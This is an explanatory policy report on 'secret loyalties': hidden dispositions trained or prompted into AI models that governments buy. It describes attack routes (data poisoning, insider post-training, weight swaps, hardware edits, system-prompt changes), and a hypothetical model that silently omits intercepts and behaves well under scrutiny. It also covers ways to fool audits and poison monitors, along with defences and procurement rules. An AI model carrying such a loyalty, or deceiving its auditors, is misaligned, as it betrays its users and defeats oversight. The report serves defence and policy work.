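# Assurance against secret loyalties in AI bought by governments

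## What a secret loyalty is and how one could get into a government's AI

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone has deliberately put into an AI model, without disclosing it, to advance one actor's interests. That actor, called the model's principal, could be a foreign state, the company that built the model, one of its executives, or a politician. Most research on the problem dates from 2025 and 2026, when governments already used general-purpose models heavily. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

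Suppose an intelligence agency buys a model to condense each night's intercepts and field reports into a two-page summary, and the model is secretly loyal to a foreign minister. On most nights the summary is as good as a careful analyst's. One night three intercepts tie the minister to an arms shipment, and the summary covers everything except those three. Each sentence in it is true, so a reader would have to go back to the raw intercepts to find the gap, and the agency bought the model to save its staff from reading those.

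The US military has already come close to acting on faulty text of this sort. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News, describes how the military almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false US intelligence report, prepared with AI help, that it was carrying nuclear components. Nobody suggests tampering in that case; the report was an ordinary error.

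### How a model is made, and where a loyalty could enter

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. Developers produce the weights in two stages. In pre-training, computers process an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, and gradually adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next word better. The resulting model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further, using much smaller sets of example conversations, and scores that people or other models give to its answers. The finished weights are a file, and serving the model means loading that file onto computers that answer users' requests. The operator usually also puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types.

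An attacker could work at any of these points, and the main difference between them is the access each one takes.

Poisoning public data requires the least access, because anybody can put text on the internet. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not approve. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. In experiments, as few as 250 poisoned documents have been enough to create a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. But an outsider cannot control whether the developer's filters let the text through or what the model learns from it, and it is unclear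 whether such an imprecise method could install a sophisticated loyalty.

Post-training data gives an attacker more control. Most of it sits on the developer's own systems, so poisoning it usually takes an insider or someone using an insider's credentials. An attacker with that access can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the web. If a company trains on its users' ratings, a coordinated group of outsiders could also poison the data by drawing out slanted answers and giving them a thumbs-up.

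An attacker with access to the finished model file doesn't need to tamper with the developer's training data. They can train a poisoned copy elsewhere and swap it in, or edit the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne worry about swaps but give direct edits a low priority, because crude edits such as zeroing weights or adding random noise leave obvious marks. That priority now looks too low. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's team planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, and reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

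An attacker can also tamper with a model later, while it is being served. Scripps News reports that the security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights through the hardware running it, which vastly raised the probability that the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attacker generally needs access to the data centre's network, and certain protections have to be off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that strong memory protection can block the attack.

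The system prompt is plain text, so changing it takes no machine learning. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorized change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). The company also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had offered a similar explanation for an incident in February. The May change came to light within days because Grok posted in public and repeated itself, but an instruction to leave one name out of a classified summary would have been much harder to notice.

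### Bias, backdoors, and loyalties narrow and broad

Not every slanted model has a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, set aside overt loyalties, such as a directive that a company publishes in its specification for the model, because regulators, customers and the public can see those and object. They place the hidden ones on two axes, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a research organisation's summary of the paper, sets out briefly. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a model that assesses every context for itself. Action breadth runs from one act fixed in advance to any act that the model selects by its own judgment. The intelligence agency's summaries would suffer differently depending on where a model falls:

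| | When it shows | What the model does | Effect on the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ideological bias | Whenever the subject comes up | Leans the same way each time | Every item about one country reads a little too kindly |
| Backdoor | When a particular trigger appears in the input | One act that the attacker fixed beforehand | A code word in an intercept makes that intercept disappear |
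| Narrow secret loyalty | Under limited conditions that the attacker chose | Favours the principal in a limited way | Items that incriminate the minister go missing |
| Broad secret loyalty | Whenever the model assesses that acting would help the principal | Whatever would serve the principal | Omissions, false doubts about a witness, or months of faultless work while scrutiny is high |

General bias need not serve anyone in particular, and a model can learn it from unbalanced text without anyone intending it. It is also the easiest of these to find, because an evaluator can ask about sensitive subjects repeatedly and read the answers. Banerjee and Aarne concede that people will still disagree about what counts as neutral.

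For the narrow kind, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, offer a definition that an experimenter can measure. Take a principal A and an activation condition c, and compare the trained model with the same model before the loyalty went in. If c is present, the probability of outputs that favour A rises:

P(output favours A | c), trained model > P(output favours A | c), original model

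If c is absent, the two models behave alike. The definition also requires that the loyalty be in place before deployment, that the model not reveal it, and that the loyalty do harm when active. Lamerton and Roger place backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum, with no sharp line between a backdoor with a flexible enough trigger and a narrow loyalty.

*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* explains that in a backdoor, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the act during training. In a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model works out how to advance it in each new situation. The two can also be combined, as when a password switches on an open-ended loyalty. Tools that search for a fixed trigger may find nothing if the loyalty has none. Examiners can't list every possible trigger, but the number of plausible principals is limited, so they can list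 governments, companies and executives and test the model for favouritism towards each.

Terminology varies, but Banerjee and Aarne reserve "secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without needing a trigger. They think such a loyalty differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that the method of attack may be identical. For example, poisoned data that gives a weak model a simple bias could give a much stronger model a strategy for serving the attacker.

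### Who might implant one

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers because they have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging industrial control systems and nuclear programmes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) ranks the leaders of AI companies first. Much of the disagreement comes from the different periods they consider. Banerjee and Aarne cover every sort of tampering, including backdoors that are feasible today, while Forethought considers a future company where AI systems have replaced most of the researchers. A chief executive there could order those systems to make the next generation of AI loyal to him without any employee knowing.

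For a buyer the ranking matters less than the question of whom it can still believe.

If a foreign state poisoned public data from outside, the vendor is also a victim. Its engineers have good reason to help with the search, and its records are worth reading, but the buyer may doubt whether the company's security was competent enough to notice the attack. If an employee with legitimate access planted the loyalty, the records may be worthless even if management is honest, because the employee could have edited them. The buyer then needs logs that no single person can change. If a foreign service recruited the employee, the buyer faces both problems.

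An executive is harder to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The vendor's logs and signed assurances then all come from the suspect's own organisation, so the buyer has to look for evidence that the vendor did not produce, such as tests by an outside examiner or the results of running another company's model on the same material.

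The last possibility is an official of the buying government. That official might write the specification, choose the examiner or receive the audit report, so the purchasing agency cannot just trust its own process. A body outside the official's control, such as a legislature or a court, would have to check the work. Forethought therefore recommends building technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. It separately discusses a head of state who openly demands systems that obey him. That may be just as dangerous, but the loyalty is not secret, so opponents can at least see it.

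### What has happened and what is forecast

Lamerton and Roger built narrow secret loyalties in the laboratory by further training three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 60,237 synthetic conversations. The principal was a politician. Each model learned to encourage users, even towards violence or sabotage, when they held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on. It learned to refuse in the other conversations, which lacked the extreme views or involved a different politician. In new test conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when it should have, and at most 1% of the time for the wrong politician.

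The counterexamples kept the loyalty narrow. A version trained without them wrongly favoured other politicians in 19% of tests. Black-box audits, in which the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, did not reliably identify the loyal models. Even when the examiner already knew whom the model was loyal to, the audits missed the loyalty most of the time.

The largest of these models has 32 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards, and urging a user to commit violence is cruder than dropping three intercepts from a summary. Still, the agency's case involves much the same elements: one named principal, a recognisable condition and a limited response. Lamerton and Roger did not test omission, but nothing in their method obviously rules it out. Their audits also cast doubt on the view in Forethought's 2025 report that developers could then train only basic, easily discovered deception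 into a model.

Broad loyalties are still a forecast. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project page from a research training programme, lists as an open question how broad a loyalty researchers can build. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them in the near future. Models are improving fast, so a buyer should not rely for long on the judgment that they lack these abilities.

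People also disagree about how hard the training would be. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that instilling a general goal should take more poisoned data than instilling a simple trigger. A commenter on the essay strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model already knows enough about, say, the Chinese Communist Party and its aims, so training only has to attach a cue to behaviour the model can already produce. The author agreed that the model has the knowledge but held that the difficult part is instilling a lasting disposition to act on it. Nobody has settled this by experiment.

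Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* predicts that data poisoning attacks will become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. But these attacks can seriously harm an intelligence agency well before then.

The most often cited case from a deployed product is Grok 4. In July 2025 the software developer Willison asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel" (*Grok*, 2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported similar searches on abortion and immigration, but not on a nonpolitical question about the best type of mango. The news agency AFP found that Grok did not cite Musk in most of its own tests, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok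 chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*.

This looks like favouritism towards an individual, and Kwon and colleagues mention it as a warning, but it does not prove that anyone planted a loyalty. The searches appeared in a reasoning log that users could read, whereas a secret loyalty would presumably be hidden. The system prompt, which Grok repeated on request, included an instruction to consult sources from all sides but none about Musk. The behaviour was also inconsistent. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides, and in another user's session it consulted its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that the model had connected its own name with xAI and xAI with Musk, then searched for an opinion to adopt. xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July.

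But xAI was explaining its own product. If someone had deliberately trained the model to search this way, the searches might have looked the same from outside. xAI changed the system prompt and also promised to fix the underlying model, which suggests that the cause was at least partly in the weights. To establish intent, an investigator would have to see what xAI trained the model on and which answers it rewarded.

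### The proposed checks

Researchers and officials have proposed checks at every stage from a model's training data to its use. A buyer can ask for provenance, the record of where the training data came from and what the developer did to it. It can also ask for signed weights with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) and for hardware attestation, a chip's signed statement about which software and files it is running. Someone can repeat the training run and compare results. Examiners can audit the model for hidden objectives, either from outside or in a white-box audit, where they can see the weights and internal activations. A contract can forbid changes to the approved version and require a copy of the weights to be held in escrow by a third party. The vendor can sign a statement that the model has no hidden loyalty, and an independent body can certify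 it. In 2025, Forethought urged governments to require safeguards, including audits for secret loyalties, "through terms of procurement, regulation, and legislation", and to buy military AI from more than one provider. It also warned that checks at purchase may come too late, because if a company's internal AI systems were already loyal to one of its executives, they could put great effort into getting the company's products past the buyer's tests.

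## How to tell a meaningful requirement from paperwork

Nobody can directly inspect whether a model meets a buyer's requirement that it have no secret loyalty. The vendor can sign a statement that it does, but that statement covers months of work the buyer never saw. The claim is easier to check if the buyer breaks it into smaller claims, each about whether a specific thing happened.

### The chain of claims

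The agency that bought the summarising model needs all of these to be true:

1. The developer trained the model on the data that it declared.
2. The training ran as declared, with no extra stage.
3. The delivered weights came out of that run.
4. The model that answers the agency's requests is the delivered one, with the approved system prompt.
5. The model behaves as its specification says.
6. All of this stays true after every update.

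If any one of them is false, the minister's three intercepts can still go missing. An insider could add conversations to the post-training data and leave them off the list. Even if the list is complete, the insider could run another short round of training after the declared run has ended. Even if there was no extra training, an attacker could swap in a copy with a secret loyalty at delivery. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers guard against swaps by signing each saved version of the weights and checking the signatures at every stage. But an attacker could leave the right weights in place and change the system prompt instead, for example by adding the password that triggers a backdoor.

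The claim about behaviour is needed because a model can be disloyal even when every record is accurate. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned training examples look so ordinary that a language model told exactly how the attack works still fails to filter them out. A developer hit by this attack would declare every example in good faith, and the declared training run would still put the loyalty into the delivered weights.

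Updates can invalidate earlier checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, uses the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that make an old audit misleading. The weights may stay the same while the company changes the system prompt, the databases that the model searches, or the rules that send some users' requests to a different model. Outside evaluators already deal with providers that switch to weaker models without notice when their servers are overloaded. These switches aren't malicious, but a buyer who can't detect them would also miss a switch made to cause harm.

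### The test

For each requirement, the buyer can ask whether a dishonest vendor would fail it more often than an honest one, and who would discover the failure.

A clause that requires the vendor to submit its policy on training-data security gives no evidence about loyalty, because honest and dishonest vendors would both submit one, probably in much the same words. A clause that lets an examiner chosen by the agency draw a thousand entries at random from the data log and ask for the underlying files gives better evidence. A vendor that had rewritten part of the log would need to have forged matching files in advance, and some would make mistakes.

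Whether a requirement is meaningful can also depend on who the attacker is. Comparing the hash of the running weights with the hash of the approved file would reveal the change if a foreign hacker had replaced the file in the data centre. But it would never detect a loyalty that an executive had trained in before approval, because the approved file would already contain it.

Reports of a failure must also reach someone who can act on them and isn't a suspect. An alarm that goes only to the vendor's security team is of little use if that team answers to whoever the model is secretly loyal to. Automatic monitors can be compromised too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their paper, cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier, a model that screens another model's conversations. The classifier lost so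 little robustness that testers could miss the backdoor. The summary advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, based on the difference between finding a company's mistakes and finding its lies. Its costs are rough estimates, and its dates for the upper two levels assume heavy investment soon after January 2026.

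| Level | What the auditors get | What they would still miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of queries, plus the company's own statements | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months of work, internal documents, staff interviews, partial access to internals | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
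| 3 | Several years of white-box access and monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous verification, including hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A secret loyalty is by definition something that somebody is hiding, so a clean report at the lowest level is almost no evidence about whether one exists, though it may be good evidence about how careless the company is.

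### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on the comparison between honest and dishonest vendors. Let p be the probability that a model is secretly loyal before the audit, and d the audit's detection rate, the share of models with a planted loyalty that it identifies. Assume that honest vendors always pass. Then:

P(loyal | passed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

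Suppose 1 model in 100 has a secret loyalty. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are loyal and 9,900 are clean. An audit with a 10% detection rate catches 10 of the loyal models, while the other 90 and all the clean ones pass. The chance that a model that passed is loyal is therefore 90 in 9,990, or 0.90%. With a 95% detection rate, only 5 loyal models pass, and the chance is 5 in 9,905, or 0.05%.

The prior of 1 in 100 is invented, since nobody knows the real share, but the comparison between the audits would hold just as well at 1 in 1,000. The weak audit barely changes the buyer's estimate of the risk, while the strong one cuts it to about a twentieth of the prior. Yet both audits would produce the same sentence in a report: "We found no evidence of a hidden loyalty." To interpret that sentence, the buyer needs the detection rate, which somebody has to measure by running the same audit on models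 with planted loyalties. That rate can be very low. When the examiner did not know the principal, the five static black-box techniques that Lamerton and Roger tried never detected the loyalty, so a pass on such a test would leave the estimated risk unchanged at 1%.

Honest vendors don't always pass. In another of Lamerton and Roger's tests, which used an automated auditor, their smallest model behaved loyally in 40% of transcripts after they trained it to be loyal, while the same model without that training produced loyal-looking output in 70%. The samples were small, but an examiner who rejected models on that evidence would have rejected the clean model more often.

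False alarms barely change how likely a model that passes is to be clean, but they make a failure much weaker evidence that a model is poisoned. If the audit with the 95% detection rate also failed 5% of clean models, it would fail 590 of the 10,000 models, and 495 of those would be clean. Forethought stresses avoiding false positives because most training runs will not be poisoned. If five out of six failures turn out to be false alarms, an agency will probably start approving models despite failed audits.

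The result also applies only to the model that the examiner saw. Suppose half of the dishonest vendors submit a clean model for audit and then serve a loyal one. The strong audit still catches 95% of the other half, but that is only 47.5% of all dishonest vendors. The chance that a vendor which passed is serving a loyal model rises about tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.53%. The added risk comes from failing to confirm that the vendor serves the model it submitted, not from any weakness in the audit itself.

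### Plans A, B and C

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Davidson sorted an AI company's possible defences against secret loyalties into three plans, according to which parts of the chain the company secures.

| | Tracks all training data | Audits the trained model | Prevents swaps | A likely way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recorded data that looks innocent to the filters and the audit |
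| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes | Poisoned data that nobody recorded |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No | A loyal model in place of the audited one |

Tracking here means keeping a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. The company can filter the data before training, or save it for the examiners to use when they audit the finished model. Preventing swaps means making sure no one substitutes a different prompt or different weights.

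Davidson wrote of Plan C, "I suspect this is the current situation for frontier AI companies." If so, an attacker probably wouldn't use data poisoning, because it would be easier to fine-tune or prompt a separate copy to be loyal and deploy it. Better auditing methods wouldn't help, because auditors would never examine the loyal copy. Davidson expected Plan B to eventually be insufficient and would accept it only as a stopgap. Davidson was more hopeful about Plan A, and thought companies would more likely than not have adopted it by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could speed up the engineering. That prediction gives little assurance to a government buying models now.

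The suspicion about Plan C is one researcher's guess, in a note that Forethought labelled rough. Outsiders had little means of checking it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026 most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users and rarely if ever saw training data or even basic documents about training.

Davidson also treats the company as the defender, but a buyer can't always do that. If an executive is the principal, the buyer needs both the measures in Plan A and a way for an outsider to confirm that the company took them.

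### How checks turn into box-ticking

A requirement that passes the test on paper can still lose its value once vendors and officials put it into practice. This happened with the US Department of Defense's early cybersecurity rules, which let suppliers attest to their own compliance. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, recounts that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found them failing some of the most basic controls. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. Even if all of that 13% were among the claimants, fewer than one claim in five was true. These figures don't show how many suppliers lied and how many misread the rules, but buyers who relied on the false claims were misled in either case.

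Proper checking costs more, and suppliers resist it. Schoemaker puts the cost at about $14,300 a year for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment with certification. After suppliers and agencies objected, the department planned to cut the number of vendors that needed an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Some of that cut was reasonable, because the plan kept audits for systems that would hold sensitive information.

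Documents also go unread when the buyer has nobody trained to read them. Suppliers had to meet the cybersecurity rules by 2017, but the department did not set training requirements for its own staff until 2020. In 2019 its inspector general found that officials were failing to verify the security of contractors' networks. An ordinary contracting officer would find a log of a language model's training data even harder to judge.

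A vendor can meet a loose requirement through careful wording alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that outside evaluators do little to verify companies' safety claims, partly because the claims are too vague to verify. A clause asking for "reasonable measures against hidden behaviour" would invite similarly vague claims, since almost any description of a security programme would satisfy it.

An exact limit isn't enough if the auditor's income depends on the result. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where firms chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed the market to reward accurate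 reporting. The share of plants falsely reported as compliant fell substantially, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The evidence from Gujarat is better than most evidence cited about audits because it comes from an experiment. It suggests that a government should choose and pay the examiner itself. But it doesn't show that this would be enough, because honest auditors in Gujarat could measure emissions, whereas an honest examiner of a language model may still miss nearly every secret loyalty.

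Vendors can also influence what the examiner looks at. An AI company keeps many versions of its models, including ones fine-tuned for particular customers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit may cover only the most visible or best-behaved. The company could submit its public chatbot and leave out the version the agency uses. Even an accurate report on the chatbot would not show whether the agency's version has a secret loyalty. Boeing had even more influence over the checking of its 737 MAX, because it certified 96% of the parts itself. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived undue pressure from management.

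### What paperwork is still good for

A requirement can be worth having even if it detects nothing at purchase. Under the European Union's CE marking, manufacturers of many kinds of goods declare for themselves that their products meet the safety rules. But they must base the declaration on tests, keep detailed technical documents and accept legal responsibility if the product proves unsafe. Authorities check some products later and can order recalls or fines.

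Records matter most once somebody suspects a problem. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record every change to the training data, who approved each release, and what testing came before it. Suppose an analyst discovers after nine months that the model has been dropping intercepts from its summaries. Investigators could use those records to look for the change that introduced the loyalty and work out which summaries to redo; otherwise the agency might have to distrust all nine months of them. A contract can also require companies to disclose problems. Schoemaker credits procurement rules with getting more companies to report cyber incidents, which much of private industry is otherwise only encouraged to do.

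Requiring a named engineer to sign the data record creates a witness. Anyone planting a secret loyalty must then recruit, deceive or overrule that engineer, and each carries some risk of exposure. That risk is smaller where staff are afraid to talk, as 29% were in the Boeing surveys, so the requirement also needs to protect engineers who refuse to sign.

This sort of paperwork can't detect a secret loyalty at purchase, but it may lower the prior probability of one, because fewer people will attempt something that leaves a signed trail. Nobody has measured how much. The effect presumably depends on whether the vendor makes the records as the work happens, whether it stores a copy where its own executives can't alter it, and what the legal penalty is for signing a false statement. The effect would be weakest against a foreign intelligence service that poisons public text from outside the vendor,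 because the service never has to sign anything.

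## What US federal buying rules ask of AI vendors, 2024 to 2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, and the General Services Administration (GSA) write most of the general rules that US agencies follow when they buy AI. OMB sends agencies memoranda about what their contracts must contain. GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, and it writes standard clauses for them. Between September 2024 and October 2026 they issued four memoranda and three public versions of one clause. None of these rules is aimed at secret loyalties. One memorandum suggested a kind of training record that a buyer could check, but the record was optional and the memorandum lasted about six months.

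Most of these rules would not apply to the intelligence agency with the summarising model, because the memoranda on buying AI exempt intelligence agencies, national security systems or both, and leave them to other policies. This section mainly describes the standard for civilian agencies, plus the Defense Department's version of it.

### Training logs, briefly

The first memorandum, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), is dated 24 September 2024. It suggested that agencies ask contractors for training logs showing where the data came from, how the contractor cleaned it and what settings it used, in enough detail for someone to reproduce or verify the training. Vendors were also to document the training procedure, where practicable, to demonstrate the model's authenticity and provenance. "Trained model artifacts", which would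 presumably include the weights, should be available for the agency to examine.

These provisions come closer than any later rule to testing the first three claims in the chain, which concern the data, the training run and the resulting weights. But an agency "may consider requesting" the logs, so a vendor could decline and still win the contract. For AI that affected people's rights or safety, agencies had to consider whether they needed details of the training data's source and selection, but did not always have to obtain them. Young mentioned data poisoning as a risk of training on the agency's own data, but a secret loyalty could be introduced long before the agency hands over any data.

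The memorandum required contracts for AI affecting rights or safety to comply by 1 December 2024. For other AI, it covered only solicitations issued at least 180 days after its date, that is, from 23 March 2025. OMB rescinded it on 3 April, eleven days later, so there is little experience to show whether AI companies would have handed over useful logs.

The replacement, M-25-22, focuses more on competition, cost and the risk of depending on one vendor. The main text of this memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), doesn't mention training logs or model artefacts. It keeps a good rule on testing from the earlier memorandum: when agencies run independent evaluations, they must use data they have defined themselves, the vendor should not have access to it, and it should resemble the data in real use as closely as possible. Withholding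 the data prevents the vendor from training a model to pass the test. However, agencies may also let the vendor do the testing, as long as they monitor it closely and get detailed results.

A companion memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers how agencies use AI after they have it. It requires testing before deployment for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test another way, either by querying the service and observing the answers or by giving its evaluation data to the vendor and getting results back. The second option is hard to reconcile with M-25-22, because the vendor sees the test and can choose which model to run it on.

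M-25-21 sets few requirements on training data. Agencies must summarise the data behind a high-impact system in an impact assessment, and are encouraged to document the data's provenance where practicable. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in writing.

### The "unbiased AI" documents

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. On 11 December OMB issued instructions for carrying it out in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought 2025). The memorandum sets out the order's two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", says developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological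 judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily access them.

The neutrality principle is the closest federal policy comes to banning secret loyalties, because it covers slant that is both intentional and hidden from the user. But a model could have a secret loyalty that is not partisan or ideological, such as protecting one foreign minister from an arms investigation. The truth-seeking principle might cover the omission of the three intercepts from the summary, although the vendor could reply that every sentence in the summary was true.

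Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things in each solicitation for a language model:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's own summary of such matters as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

A vendor with a secretly loyal model could supply all of these as easily as an honest vendor could, so they count as paperwork under the test in the previous section. Most are probably on the vendor's website already.

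An agency can ask for more if the planned use warrants it. The enhanced list includes training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, content filters, the vendor's bias test results, any training done outside the United States, and changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. The agency can also ask a reseller what it has added to the developer's model.

Some of this would help a suspicious buyer. An agency that holds the approved system prompt could compare the live one against it, though the memorandum doesn't require this. Vendors may also offer tools for comparing the outputs of several models, which would let the intelligence agency run another company's model over the same intercepts. Or the agency could ask for a feature that makes the model cite its sources, then use a simple program to list every intercept the summary doesn't cite. Most nights the list would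 be long, since a two-page summary leaves out most intercepts, but it would include the three about the minister.

The bias tests are less useful. Vought gives the example of paired prompts, in which a tester asks matching questions about opposing sides of a political topic and compares the answers. This could reveal a general slant, but a model with a narrow loyalty that activates only for one minister and one kind of evidence would probably pass. The vendor also runs the tests itself.

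M-26-04 also discourages the most thorough kind of audit, one that examines the model's weights. Under the memo, agencies should avoid, where practicable, terms that compel a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights". An agency could still try to negotiate for an examiner to inspect the weights on the vendor's premises, but its contracting officer would have to argue for a departure from the memo's default.

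In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticised the lack of a minimum standard for the cards. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI described the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. In the card it published later, it acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on how it was addressing this. Cards like these would satisfy the memorandum, but an examiner could not use them to check what went into a model.

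Hickok also objected that complaints about outputs usually go to the vendor, which then decides whether to act. This is a serious problem if the vendor's own staff planted the loyalty. M-26-04 partly answers the objection by also requiring agencies to set up a process for their own users to report violations. Hickok also complained that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves, but M-26-04 adds to M-25-22 without replacing it, so the earlier rules on independent testing still apply. It is less clear whether agencies follow them. Hickok quotes the government as saying of USAI.gov, its shared AI platform, that it does not "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers."

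Under the OMB memorandum, agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend a contract. In September 2025, xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 per agency. If changing that contract proved impracticable, it could run until about March 2027 without the new terms. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

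### GSA's clause in three versions

OMB's memoranda leave agencies to write their own contract terms, whereas GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is ready-made contract text. The clause is mainly meant to protect government data, but it also covers suppliers, foreign control, changes and testing.

GSA released the first widely discussed draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* in March 2026. After heavy criticism from industry, it published a revised draft on 17 June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) compared the two drafts in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. GSA issued the final version on 28 September as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulation that takes effect without a full rulemaking. It applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts.

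| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for incidental use and common commercial products | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Suppliers | Main contractor answers for every provider of the AI | Separate flowdown clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Flowdown only to subcontractors that handle government data |
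| Foreign control | Ban on foreign AI, including components | Preference for US-run systems, with limits on foreign control | Preference for US-run systems, plus disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before adding or changing a provider; 7 days after finding more bias or weaker safeguards | Much the same, plus immediate notice of emergency changes | 30 days before a material change; 5 business days after a provider announces that it is retiring a model; separate rules for degradation and emergencies |
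| Notice of incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours for known breaches of the clause by suppliers, plus incident reports | 72 hours for security incidents and for known material violations |
| Government testing | Automated tests of the live system at any time | Right to run automated tests kept | Right to run automated tests kept |

The final clause changed flowdown, the passing of contract duties down to suppliers. Under the June version, a company that developed a model would have had its own set of duties. The final version attaches duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes Nvidia executive Bruce Andrews: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This is sensible for privacy, since a company that never sees the data can't leak it. But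 a company can train a secret loyalty into a model without seeing government data. If one firm develops the model and another hosts it for the agency, the duties may apply only to the host.

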